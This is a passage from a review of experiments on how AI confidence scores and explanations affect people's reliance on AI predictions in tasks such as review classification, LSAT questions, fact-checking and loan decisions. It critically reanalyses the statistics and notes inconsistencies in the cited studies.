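Reading habits may explain part of this effect. Among participants who mentioned using the highlights, 27% on beer reviews and 32% on book reviews said they used them to read faster. A person who skims the words supporting the AI's answer can easily miss evidence against it. For instance, a review may open with praise, which the AI highlights, and end with a complaint.

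Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law-school data by comparing participants with an ideal decision-maker who knows, for each question, whether the AI or an unaided person is more likely to be right. Participants followed the AI more often than this ideal decision-maker would, but that reduced their accuracy only slightly, so telling them to trust the AI less would not have helped much. Following it on the wrong questions reduced their accuracy far more. Explanations didn't significantly reduce either loss. The main analysis fits the ideal decision-maker to the observed answers, which exaggerates what real people could achieve, but a more cautious version led to the same conclusions.

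Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, explaining its top answer improved accuracy by 5% compared with the score alone. Each person saw eight AI errors, so the gain was less than half a review per person and may be chance. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of these errors obvious and learned to be wary because they saw the correct answer after each review. One participant reported ignoring the AI's advice after it led to two wrong answers. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they give an inconsistent explanation, attributing the small benefit of AI help on book reviews to people and the AI often making the same errors.

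### How participants used the score

After the task, participants described in their own words how they had used the AI, and the researchers classified 409 of these answers. In each task, more than 70% of participants reported considering the recommendation without simply following or ignoring it. Some looked at it before reading the case, while others decided for themselves first and then used it as a check. The share who mostly ignored the AI was 30% on book reviews, 23% on beer reviews and 11% on law-school questions, where its help could benefit people most.

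Ninety participants, or 22%, mentioned using the confidence score, and the proportion was about the same whether or not they also saw explanations. Of the 90, 24 described a cut-off below which they distrusted the AI, which was called Marvin in the experiment. One wrote, "If Marvin was above 85% confidence, I took his word for it." The average cut-off was 83% on beer reviews and 89% on book reviews. Everyone who gave a cut-off for the law-school questions said 90%. The lowest cut-off in any task was 65%.

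With a calibrated score, a simple rule is to follow the AI when the score is higher than one's own chance of being right on the case. The average cut-off on beer reviews roughly fits this rule, since it is close to the 82% accuracy of participants working alone. But a fixed cut-off doesn't account for how hard each case is for the person, and cases with low scores may be hard for people too, as they were in the income task. The 90% cut-off on the law-school questions looks much too strict for people who were right about two-thirds of the time alone, although the inflated scores gave them some reason for caution.

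These answers probably understate how many people used the score. The question was about the AI's information in general, and some participants may have used the score without mentioning it.

Among participants who saw explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% said they used them to check the AI's reasoning. Checking was especially rare on the law-school questions, perhaps because evaluating an argument takes more effort than glancing at highlighted words.

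### Adaptive explanations

The adaptive display was meant to keep the benefit of explanations when the AI was right and avoid the harm when it was wrong. In the pilot study, people who saw reasons for both answers were less inclined to follow wrong recommendations, but they also benefited less from right ones. Bansal and colleagues therefore showed reasons for both answers only when the AI was likely to be wrong. For each review task, they set the threshold at the median confidence score, about 89%, so that half of the 50 reviews fell above it and half below.

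| Reviews in each task | AI right | AI wrong | What people saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 24 | 1 | Reasons for the top answer |
| Below the threshold | 18 | 7 | Reasons for both answers |

The threshold separated the AI's errors from its correct answers well, and the display changed people's behaviour as intended. Below the threshold, people agreed with the AI less often than people who saw an explanation for only its top answer. Above it, they still tended to follow the AI. But their overall accuracy was no better than that of people who saw only the score.

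When people reject more of the AI's predictions, their accuracy improves only if more than half of the extra rejections are of wrong predictions. Even below the threshold, the AI was right on 72% of reviews, so rejecting extra predictions there at random would tend to create more errors than it corrected. Seeing reasons for both answers may make people doubt the AI without helping them decide which answer is correct.

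The gain also has to come almost entirely from the low-confidence reviews. Someone who follows the AI on all 25 reviews above the threshold gets 24 right. To beat the 89% average of people who saw only the score, they must get at least 21 of the other 25 right, and the AI gets only 18 of those. The researchers didn't try to find the best threshold, and a lower one would have reserved the opposing reasons for predictions more likely to be wrong.

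*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar display on questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. People saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 test questions, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right (p = .006) and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong (p = .21).

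The second increase may be due to chance, but there was no sign that the display made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. However, Xu and colleagues compared the display with no help, so the improvement may have come from seeing two plausible answers rather than from the explanations. They also found that people tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct. This tendency would limit the value of any display that relies on people weighing both sides.

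*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested adapting explanations to the person's trust instead of the AI's confidence. Participants answered science questions or, if they were doctors, diagnosed written cases. They always saw a simulated AI's prediction and confidence score, so this experiment, too, tested what explanations add to a score. After each of 30 questions or cases, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When trust was 4 or lower, one group saw an explanation supporting the next prediction. When trust was high, another group saw reasons why the next prediction might be wrong.

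When people initially disagreed with the AI, supporting explanations improved final accuracy by 10–19% if trust was low, and opposing explanations improved it by 8–20% if trust was high. Showing supporting explanations in every case did not bring similar improvements. This fits the results on beer reviews and law-school questions. If explanations mainly persuade people to agree with the AI, they should help people who are too sceptical and harm people who are too trusting, with little effect on average.

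The evidence for this is fairly weak. Each group had only 20 or 30 people, and participants had to wait 15 seconds after a supporting explanation appeared before answering. In a separate test, a 10-second pause without an explanation also reduced overreliance when trust was high, so part of the benefit may come from slowing people down. The comparison also selects cases by a trust rating that earlier explanations may have changed. Low-trust participants may therefore differ between groups, even though the researchers assigned the groups at random.

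### Convincing explanations and checkable ones

On the reviews, participants were not significantly more accurate with the better-written expert explanations in the adaptive display than with the LIME ones (p = .19 for beer and p = .43 for books). They did seem to prefer the expert version to the score alone. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw it found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the score, and on book reviews 65% did, compared with 49%. The researchers had chosen the phrases to be convincing, and an explanation that is equally convincing whether the AI is right or wrong can't help people tell which it is.

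Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations should show people when the AI's reasoning is sound. Two of the co-authors, Fok and Weld (2023), later developed this into a more general theory in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that explanations help only if they let people verify that a prediction is correct, and that this is difficult in most tasks, whatever the explanation. Highlighted words are poor for verification because they show which words influenced the AI, but a person still has to read the whole review to find out whether those words represent it fairly. In a question-answering study, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

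Newer explanations have produced a much larger gain on LSAT questions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 80 science and engineering students answered ten of these questions with predictions from GPT-5, which was right on six. One group saw only the predictions. The other three groups also saw either a probability for each answer, GPT-5's own explanations, or expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

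| Shown with the prediction | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5 explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw GPT-5's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group and were the only ones to beat the AI's 60%. They followed more correct predictions and corrected more wrong ones. In the earlier experiment, explanations had made people worse at catching errors. One possible reason for the difference is that GPT-5's explanations of wrong answers contained flaws that students could find. The expert explanations of wrong answers were written to sound as good as the explanations of correct ones.

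The improvement in catching errors is less certain than the improvement in overall accuracy. Each group had 20 students, and each student saw four wrong predictions, so the percentages represent 22, 28, 29 and 38 corrections out of 80. A simple test that treats each decision as independent gives p ≈ .07 for the differences between the four groups. The paper reports a much stronger result, but it gives the same test statistic for error correction and overall accuracy, which suggests a copying mistake.

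GPT-5 also often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so the probabilities gave students little help in deciding when to doubt it. No group saw both probabilities and an explanation. The experiment therefore does not show how much GPT-5's explanations would add to a well-calibrated score.

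## Explanations as a way to understand the model

Most experiments evaluate confidence scores and explanations by how well people decide with them. Papantonis and Belle (2025), in *Why not both?*, object that this treats an explanation as an indirect confidence score. A score helps people judge how far to rely on a prediction, whereas an explanation is meant to show how the model works. If Papantonis and Belle are right, an explanation may be worth showing even if it never makes decisions more accurate. A score also doesn't show why a wrong prediction was made. They also suggest that people may reject a model they can't understand, however accurate it is.

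### Three things to understand

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, examined 32 papers that measured understanding through people's behaviour. The measures covered three things:

- The task: whether people can work out the right answer, usually measured by their accuracy with the AI's help.
- The model: whether people can tell what it will predict, which attributes drive its predictions, or what change would flip one.
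- The model's errors: whether people can tell when a prediction is wrong.

Chen and colleagues argue that an explanation derived only from the model can teach people about the model, but can't help them understand the task or the model's errors unless they already know something about the task. They imagine an alien who knows no human language and has to sort texts by topic. If the model highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model links this string to sports, but can't judge whether the link makes sense. A person who knows the language can notice when a highlighted word has nothing to do with the topic and suspect an error.

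People want to understand a model for different reasons. Doctors and loan officers mainly want the right answer. A rejected loan applicant may want to show that the model made a mistake, and an auditor may want to check whether it complies with the law. Developers want to find and fix errors. Unlike a doctor who doesn't yet know the diagnosis, they often know the right answers for their test cases, so learning how the model works can be enough to show them where it fails.

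### The experiment

Papantonis and Belle adapted the income task of Zhang and colleagues, raising the threshold to $100,000 to allow for inflation. The trials again had two steps, but participants also rated their confidence in their first answer. The experiment was a ladder with four randomly assigned groups:

1. The first group saw only the prediction.
2. The second also saw the confidence score.
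3. The third also saw two figures for how often the model is right, one for each income class.
4. The fourth also saw two charts, one of how much each attribute influenced this prediction and one of each attribute's average influence on all predictions.

Participants did 12 practice cases with feedback and then 16 main cases without it. The main cases included four for each combination of high or low model confidence and high or low expected human confidence. Low model confidence meant below 65%, and high meant above 80%. To vary human confidence, the researchers picked cases they expected people to find easy or hard, and checked their choices with 15 other people. After each main case, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had relied on the model, understood it and trusted its prediction.

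The abstract gives 120 participants, but the methods section gives 112, which fits the results better. In the explanation group, 64.3% answered one test question correctly. That matches 18 out of 28, and 28 is a quarter of 112. A quarter of 120 is 30, and no whole number out of 30 gives 64.3%.

Papantonis and Belle also describe the two figures for the income classes inconsistently. They call them recall, which is the share of people in a class whom the model identifies correctly. But according to the screen shown in their 2023 preprint of *Why not both?*, the model was correct 91% of the time when it predicted an income below $100,000, and 59% of the time when it predicted one above. That wording describes precision, which is the share of the model's predictions of a class that are correct.

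If the model was right on 75% of the main cases, as the researchers intended, the statement can't have been true of them. Half of the people in those cases earned more than $100,000, so at least two-thirds of the model's high-income predictions must have been right. If the figures are recall, they average exactly 75%, and the model was right on 59/(59 + 9), or 87%, of its high-income predictions and 91/(91 + 41), or 69%, of its low-income ones. The screen would then have made the high-income predictions look less reliable than the low-income ones, when they were actually more reliable.

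### Accuracy

The first two columns of results below come from the preprint. The numbers of switches are calculated from the published accuracy gains and the share of switches that were right, with 28 people and 448 answers per group.

| Shown to participants | First answers right | Final answers right | Switches to the model's answer | Switches that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 70.5% | 77.9% | 81 | 57 |
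| Plus score | 74.1% | 78.5% | 58 | 39 |
| Plus class rates | 77.6% | 79.9% | 64 | 37 |
| Plus explanations | 76.7% | 78.3% | 41 | 24 |

Final accuracy was significantly above the model's 75% in every group except the one that saw only the prediction. Papantonis and Belle conclude that a score is enough to improve accuracy. But the groups with and without the score finished only 0.6 points apart, and the lower ends of their confidence intervals were 75.0% and 74.7%, so the experiment provides little evidence that the score helped.

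Adding explanations to the score and class rates didn't raise accuracy either. Final accuracy was 1.6 points lower with explanations, and the published intervals suggest the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about six points to a gain of about three.

The gains came mostly from cases where the person was unsure and the model was confident. In these cases, accuracy rose by 22 points with the prediction alone, 11 with the score, 7 with the class rates and 8 with the explanations. All but the 7-point gain were significant. The group shown only the prediction gained the most, so people didn't need to see the model's confidence to benefit. They may have been more willing to switch when they were unsure. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of initial confidence lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting AI recommendation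 by about 42%.

When both the person and the model were confident, accuracy fell by 5.35 points, or six answers out of 112, both in the group that saw explanations and in the group that saw the score and class rates without them. The fall was statistically significant only in the explanation group, and Papantonis and Belle suggest that explanations may have encouraged overreliance. But since the other group's accuracy fell by the same amount, there is little reason to attribute the fall to the explanations.

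### What people learned about the model

After the main cases, participants took a nine-question multiple-choice test adapted from *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021). The table shows how many more questions each group answered correctly, on average, than the group that saw only the prediction.

| What the questions asked | Questions | Score | Score and class rates | Score, class rates and explanations |
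|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most and least influential attributes overall | 2 | −0.14 | 0.00 | +0.96 |
| Most influential attribute for one person | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.64 |
| Which change would flip a prediction | 2 | −0.04 | −0.14 | +0.89 |
| What the model would predict | 2 | +0.25 | +0.14 | +0.50 |
| Whether a prediction was right | 2 | +0.25 | +0.04 | −0.04 |

The explanation group did significantly better on the first four types of question, and no other group did significantly better on any. This is the clearest benefit of explanations in the experiment, but some of the gains are less impressive than others. The questions about overall influence mainly tested memory, since participants had seen a chart with the answer on every case. Remembering the most influential attribute would also help with the questions about flipping a prediction, which offered changes such as getting married or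 working five more hours a week.

The question about one person is more informative. None of the 84 people in the three groups without explanations answered it correctly, although about 10 would have done so by guessing randomly among the eight attributes. They must have shared a mistaken idea of what drove the prediction, and explanations seem to have corrected it for 18 of the 28 people who saw them.

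Only the explanation group had to pass a comprehension test to take part, answering at least two of three questions about the charts correctly. This probably removed some less attentive or less able people and may have inflated the group's scores. The screening can hardly account for a difference between 18 out of 28 and none out of 84, but it could more easily account for the group's advantage in predicting the model's answers, where its gain was only a quarter of a question larger than the gain with the score alone.

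The test also didn't measure what people wrongly believed they had learned. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues asked 200 people both what an explanation showed and what it left unspecified. Feature importance explanations were among the easiest to understand, but people were also especially likely to read more into them than they contained. People who made this mistake tended to be overconfident.

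People's ratings of their own understanding are a poor substitute for testing it. In Papantonis and Belle's experiment, people who saw explanations rated their understanding higher than those who saw the confidence score, with or without class rates, but not significantly higher than those who saw only the prediction. Papantonis and Belle suggest that people who saw only the prediction assumed the model reasoned as they did, while the score reminded others of the model's uncertainty. A similar effect might explain why people in Silva and colleagues' study rated an agent as worse at explaining itself when it showed probabilities than when it showed no explanation.

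### Reliance on confident predictions

People who saw the score without class rates or explanations reported relying on the model 19.44% more when it was confident than when it was not. The preprint gives 9.87% for what appears to be the same comparison. That figure is probably a share of the seven-point scale, which would make the difference about 0.7 points. In the two groups that saw more information, reported reliance barely changed with the model's confidence.

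Papantonis and Belle see this as a sign that the extra information made people more discerning. They think people learned from the class rates that even a confident prediction could be wrong, and used the explanations to judge each prediction by its reasons. But the difference could equally have disappeared because people's trust became less calibrated.

One possible cause is that having more to look at divided people's attention, so they gave less weight to the score. However, the explanation group still reported trusting confident predictions 12.3% more than unconfident ones, so they evidently noticed the score or something related to it.

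Another possibility is that the class rates contradicted the score. A participant might see 84% confidence in a high-income prediction next to a statement that such predictions are right 59% of the time. Participants seem to have followed the rates. When they were unsure and the model was confident, those who saw the rates switched to 89% of the low-income predictions they had disagreed with, but only 41% of the high-income ones. With the score alone, the figures were 60% and 57%. These percentages come from few disagreements. If the screen misdescribed the rates, following them would have led to worse decisions, and 58% of all switches were right in the group with class rates, compared with 67% in the group with the score alone.

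The explanation group also saw the class rates, so the difference in reliance may have disappeared for reasons unrelated to the explanations. The experiment didn't include a group that saw explanations without scores or class rates, which would have helped to separate the effects.

### Whether understanding improved decisions

The explanation group knew more about the model, but there is no sign that this helped them decide when to follow it. They did no better on the test questions about whether a prediction was right. There were only two such questions, so the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement, but their decisions in the main cases showed no improvement either.

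The published switching rates give a rough estimate of how well people chose when to switch, assuming the model was right on exactly 75% of cases in each group. With explanations, people switched on about 43% of disagreements where the model was right and 27% where it was wrong. With the score and class rates alone, they switched on about 57% and 35%. Explanations therefore seem to have made people less willing to switch overall, without making them better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Bansal and colleagues observed the opposite tendency, with explanations making people agree with the AI more.

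Before they saw the model's help on the main cases, people in the prediction-only group answered correctly 70.5% of the time, compared with about 77% in the groups with class rates. The practice cases may have taught some groups more than others, or the difference may be due to chance or, in the explanation group, to the comprehension test. People who start with better answers have less to gain from the model, so comparing the groups' improvements would be biased against explanations. But final accuracy was no better with explanations either.

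Papantonis and Belle see a hint that people with explanations checked the predictions carefully. When these people switched to a high-income prediction, they were right 80% of the time, even though the screen showed a poor rate for those predictions. But the group made only 41 switches in total, and high-income predictions were more reliable than the displayed rate suggested.

Chen and colleagues' theory may explain the gap between knowledge and decisions. People may have learned how much marital status influenced the model without knowing enough about incomes to tell when that influence was misleading. Wang and Yin's experiments also suggest knowledge of the task matters. They tested explanations with 782 people predicting whether defendants would reoffend and 561 predicting which trees covered an area of forest. People felt they knew more about reoffending, and the effects of explanations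 differed greatly between the two tasks.

Another reason is that people may not use what they know. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed people pictures of meals with explanations from a simulated AI that judged the meals' fat content. Some participants predicted the AI's answer, so they had to pay attention to the explanation. Others judged the fat content themselves and could ignore the explanation. Those predicting the AI preferred explanations that showed similar meals, while those judging the fat content preferred lists of ingredients, even though they caught the AI's errors better with similar meals. Measuring how well people predict an AI, or which explanations they prefer, therefore can't replace testing their decisions.

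People who trust an AI may also be less likely to check its claims. In a fact-checking study, *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more and the underlying evidence less.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines the value of an explanation as the improvement in decisions it makes possible, and rejects valuing understanding for its own sake. An ideal decision-maker who already has the case and the prediction would gain nothing from an explanation computed from them, because it contains no new information about the right answer. Real people may still benefit if the explanation helps them use information they would otherwise miss. The same is true of a confidence score computed from the case.

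Understanding can still serve other purposes under this standard, but researchers must name the decision it should improve. A developer might need to decide which fault to fix, and an auditor whether to approve the model. The robot's sensor readings were useful in this way because they could show people that the camera needed repair. Papantonis and Belle hope that understanding will make people more willing to adopt a model and keep using it, and they propose longer studies to find out. Those studies would also need to test whether people adopt good models more readily than bad ones, because an explanation that made both equally acceptable would not help anyone choose between them.

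## Which cue people follow when both are shown

People who see both a confidence score and an explanation have to decide how much weight to give each. The two can conflict, as when a persuasive explanation comes with a low score or a weak explanation with a high one. Studies of fact-checking, loan and hiring decisions, and trivia questions provide some evidence of what people do. Everyone in these studies who saw a prediction also saw its score, so the studies can't isolate the effect of showing the score.

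### Checking claims with an AI

*Show me the evidence* tested written explanations with 208 people, who each assessed an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. The AI, an open language model called Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, had judged each claim true or false from two short documents. Participants saw the verdict with a certainty figure and could click to open the documents. They had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

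The researchers had planned to ask people whether each claim was true. But in trial sessions, people often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to make people evaluate the AI's prediction.

Participants were randomly assigned to three groups. One group saw only the AI's certainty figure, a second also read reasons for the verdict, and a third also read reasons for the AI's certainty or uncertainty.

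| | Figure only | Figure and reasons for the verdict | Figure and reasons for the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 69 | 69 | 70 |
| Predictions used | 54.2% | 57.8% | 51.8% |
| Right predictions used | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Wrong predictions used | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| High-certainty predictions used | 64.5% | 65.6% | 57.9% |
| Low-certainty predictions used | 43.8% | 50.0% | 45.7% |
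| People who opened all the documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the prediction (F(2,205) = 1.825, p = .164). The F statistic implies a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points between people. This gives a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to +10 points for the effect of adding reasons for the verdict, and about −9 to +4 points for adding reasons for the uncertainty. One decision in eight is 12.5 points, so neither explanation is likely to have changed as much as one decision per person.

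There is also little evidence that explanations made people more selective. The gap between right and wrong predictions was 37 points with the figure alone, 37 with reasons for the verdict and 39 with reasons for the uncertainty.

Across all groups, people used 62.6% of high-certainty predictions and 46.5% of low-certainty ones. This difference was highly significant, but each level had only four claims, and the high-certainty verdicts may have looked more plausible for other reasons. People also reported what they had based each decision on, and could choose more than one answer. They chose the documents 68% of the time, the explanation 52%, the verdict itself 41% and the certainty figure only 31%.

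If explanations drew attention away from the certainty figure, the gap between high and low certainty should be smaller in the groups that read them. The gap was 21 points with the figure alone, 16 with the figure plus reasons for the verdict, and 12 with the figure plus reasons for the uncertainty. Papantonis and Belle saw a similar pattern in people's reported reliance, but the differences between the groups in this study were not significant.

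### Reading the explanation instead of the evidence

Explanations had a much clearer effect on how people checked the AI. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 57% and 55% in the two groups that read explanations. Both differences were significant and of medium size. The documents were a click away in the same window, so people may check even less when sources are harder to reach.

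People in all three groups nevertheless reported using the documents about equally often, in 65% to 71% of decisions. The explanations quoted the documents, so some people may have counted reading a quotation as using a document.

Relying on quotations is risky because the AI selects them. For example, the AI judged the claim "All tea bags contain harmful microplastics" to be true, with 73% certainty. One of the two documents stated that not all tea bags contain plastic, and both described plastic-free brands. The AI left this out of its reasons and argued that most tea bags contain plastic. Someone who read only those reasons would have missed the simplest evidence that the verdict was wrong.

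People who read explanations of the AI's predictions followed slightly more wrong predictions than people who saw only the confidence score, but they also followed slightly more correct ones. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the data don't show that reading less of the evidence led to worse decisions.

### What "False, 31% certainty" means

The AI judged a claim about whether windmills ever generate as much energy as was used to build them to be false with 31% certainty. This can't be the probability that the verdict is right. A 31% chance that the claim was false would mean a 69% chance that it was true, so the AI should have chosen "true". The model also had a third label for insufficient information, but the most likely of three labels must have a probability of at least 33%.

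The researchers calculated uncertainty from the entropy of the model's probabilities for the three labels:

u = −Σ p log p.

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when the three are equally likely. The paper doesn't give the formula that turns entropy into a percentage. Under one common formula, 1 − u/log 3, where u is the entropy, 31% certainty could mean that the chosen label had a probability anywhere from about 50% to 74%. A verdict that looked likely to be wrong may therefore have been more likely right than wrong by the model's own estimate.

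Participants were unlikely to work this out, because their instructions described 99% as very high confidence that the verdict was correct and 1% as very low confidence. That wording could easily lead people to read the figure as a probability.

The certainty figure was also unrelated to correctness in this experiment. The researchers chose two right and two wrong predictions at high certainty (67–78%) and two of each at low certainty (29–49%). This design separated the effect of certainty from the effect of correctness, but it meant that participants could not make better decisions by following the figure.

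Still, people could tell right predictions from wrong ones to some extent. The predictions they used were right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for all the predictions they saw. They must have relied on the documents, the explanations or their own knowledge to tell which were right.

People might not have gained much even if the certainty figure had been informative. Suppose three of the four high-certainty predictions and one of the four low-certainty ones had been right. If people had used 62.6% of the first group and 46.5% of the second, and had no other way to tell which were right, 54% of the predictions they used would have been right, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random.

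### Explaining the uncertainty in words

A written explanation of uncertainty could in principle combine the advantages of both displays, since people can learn from it how far to trust a prediction and what to check. To write these explanations, the researchers identified passages where the claim and the documents agreed or conflicted, or where the documents conflicted with each other. They then prompted the model to describe how each passage affected its certainty, and lightly edited the results.

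Each explanation gave three reasons. The table shows how many raised the AI's certainty in its verdict and how many lowered it, according to the published text.

| Claim | Verdict | Certainty | Reasons raising it | Reasons lowering it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for background checks on gun buyers | True (right) | 76% | 3 | 0 |
| A satanic hotel in Texas | False (right) | 67% | 1 | 2 |
| Calories in a scone | True (right) | 35% | 3 | 0 |
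| Energy used to build windmills | False (right) | 31% | 1 | 2 |
| Microplastics in tea bags | True (wrong) | 73% | 0 | 3 |
| Woodland in the Lagan Valley | False (wrong) | 78% | 0 | 3 |
| Ronaldo's armband | True (wrong) | 29% | 0 | 3 |
| College students' top issue | False (wrong) | 49% | 1 | 2 |

The reasons bear little relation to the certainty figures they were meant to explain. The highest certainty, 78%, came with three reasons for doubt, while the verdict on the scone claim had 35% certainty and three reasons for confidence. One participant complained that the AI was sometimes "very contradictory and confused", which was accurate for at least these two claims.

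The reasons tracked whether the AI was right. Of the 12 reasons shown with correct verdicts, 8 raised certainty, compared with 1 of the 12 shown with wrong verdicts. Someone who rejected every verdict with three reasons for doubt would have caught three of the four errors without rejecting a correct verdict. Eight claims are too few to establish a pattern, but the result makes sense because the method looks for conflicts between a claim and the documents, and the AI's errors mostly came from ignoring what the documents said.

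For the item about college students, the materials list the verdict as "true", but the accompanying explanations treat it as "false". If participants saw this mismatch, it may have affected one of the two low-certainty errors.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes between whether people find an explanation understandable, whether it helps them achieve their goal, and whether it reflects how the model reached its output. These explanations don't seem to reflect how the model reached its certainty figure, but they did contain useful warnings. Sun's doctoral thesis reprints the fact-checking paper as a chapter, so it adds no new participants or results on this question.

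People who read reasons for the uncertainty used 32% of the wrong predictions, not much less than the 36% used by people who saw only the score. The most likely reason is that the documents contained the same warnings as the explanations, and most people without an explanation read both documents. The null result therefore bears more on whether explanations can substitute for evidence than on whether they add to a score. It doesn't show that explanations are useless where people can't easily check the evidence, or what they would add to an informative score.

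The choice offered to participants also limits the result, because someone who had spotted an error and someone who was merely unsure would both choose to do more research. Participants received a flat payment, and choosing more research carried no penalty, so they may have differed in how sure they wanted to be before using a prediction.

### Misleading confidence in loan decisions

In Cau and Spano's loan study, the confidence score was misleading. Their model, a random forest that combines the votes of 100 decision trees, was right on 83% of test cases, and everyone who saw its predictions also saw this accuracy figure and a confidence score. But the researchers deliberately included extra errors to test whether people would rely on the AI too much, so the model was right on only five of the eight loan applications.

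The AI was right on two of the four high-confidence predictions and three of the four low-confidence ones. The averages below come from the results for each application and cover the 240 people who saw predictions.

| Prediction | Confidence | Applications | People who followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High (68–85%) | 2 | 87.9% |
| Right | Low (9–43%) | 3 | 57.2% |
| Wrong | High (68–85%) | 2 | 79.2% |
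| Wrong | Low (9–43%) | 1 | 72.1% |

People followed 83.5% of the high-confidence predictions and 60.9% of the low-confidence ones. In a regression, the odds of following a prediction were about 3.4 times as high when confidence was high (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.3; coefficient 1.22, standard error 0.12). People also rated the high-confidence applications 0.41 points easier on a seven-point scale.

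Following the confidence score was a mistake here. Someone who accepted every high-confidence prediction and rejected every low-confidence one would have been right on three of the eight applications (37.5%), while someone who always copied the AI would have been right on five (62.5%). People were right 52.1% of the time.

Participants had some chance to notice the problem before the main task, when they judged eight practice applications with the same mix of right and wrong predictions and learned the correct answer after each. However, four high-confidence cases are too few to undo the impression that a confident AI is usually right, especially when its stated accuracy is 83%.

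As in the fact-checking study, the low scores can't be probabilities that the AI was right, since some were as low as 9% in a choice between two answers. People who took such a score literally would have chosen the answer the AI didn't recommend.

Forty-eight participants judged the same applications without the AI. This could help show how much of the gap between high and low confidence comes from the applications themselves, but the published breakdown omits their answers. In the journal version of the study, Cau and Spano acknowledge that the one-step format can anchor people's judgement to the AI's output.

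### Explanation styles in the loan study

Explanation style mattered less than confidence. The four styles were similar cases, bars for each attribute, an if-then rule and counterfactuals. No style significantly improved accuracy at the .01 threshold the researchers had set to allow for multiple tests. Counterfactuals came closest, with a coefficient of 0.39 (p = .015), followed by attribute bars with 0.34 (p = .035). The researchers found no sign that any style changed how strongly people responded to confidence, although such an effect could easily go undetected with groups of 48.

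Counterfactuals look more promising in an exploratory analysis, where their coefficient for accuracy is 0.87 (p = .0015) and their interaction with right predictions is −0.84 (p = .013). If wrong predictions are the baseline in the statistical model, the two coefficients nearly cancel out when the AI is right. That would mean counterfactuals helped people reject wrong predictions and had little effect on how they treated right ones.

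Cau and Spano instead conclude that counterfactuals made people follow right predictions more, based on an interaction of 0.98 between counterfactuals and right predictions in the analysis of reliance. But an interaction is a difference between two effects, so it would also be positive if people followed fewer wrong predictions. Either way, the result depends on three AI errors. If it holds up, it would be another case where preference is a poor guide to reliance, because participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than attribute bars.

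Participants also ranked what had mattered most to their decisions, but the published results contradict each other, so they can't show which cue people thought they were following. When Cau and Spano divided people by how much they enjoy demanding thinking, both groups ranked the loan details first, the explanation second and the AI's information (its prediction, confidence and accuracy) third. When they divided the same rankings by the AI's confidence, the AI's information came ahead of the explanation at high confidence and level with it at low confidence. Half of the rankings came from each confidence level, so the explanation can't be ahead overall in the first analysis and not in the second.

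### Loan and hiring decisions combined

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed part of the loan data together with data from a hiring study. In that study, people screened job candidates described by ten attributes, with predictions from a model that was right on about 78.5% of test cases. The reanalysis included only predictions with high or low confidence, and compared bars for each attribute with what Cau and Spano call model-centric explanations, which describe how the model works in general.

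The main analysis covered 1,066 decisions on which the AI was right. High confidence multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.83 (p < .001), and attribute bars multiplied them by 1.46 compared with model-centric explanations (p = .030). The two effects were roughly independent. The coefficients imply these rates of correct decisions:

| | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model-centric explanation | 49% | 73% |
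| Attribute bars | 59% | 81% |

High confidence added 22 to 24 percentage points, and attribute bars added 8 or 9. But when the AI is right, a correct decision is one that agrees with it, so these figures show which cue was associated with more agreement, not which one improved judgement.

The two odds ratios also measure different things. The confidence ratio compares different cases seen by the same people, while the explanation ratio compares different people who saw the same kind of case. Neither compares showing a confidence score or explanation with not showing it. The explanation ratio is even harder to interpret because the "model-centric" explanation in the loan study was an if-then rule for the application on the screen, which is itself a local explanation.

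The participant counts also look wrong. The paper gives 146 people from the loan study and 96 from the hiring study, but the loan study had 48 people per group, so two groups would make 96. With five correct predictions each, 96 people would make 480 decisions, close to the 472 in the analysis, so the two counts may be swapped.

A second analysis covered 133 decisions on which the AI was wrong and had low confidence. Attribute bars seemed to reduce overreliance among people who are less fond of demanding thinking and increase it among those who are fonder of it (p = .041). According to the text, copying fell from 28% to 11% in the first group, but the coefficients imply a fall from 81% to 62%. The small number of decisions and the large discrepancy make this weak grounds for giving different people different explanations.

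### Trivia teams with two AI advisers

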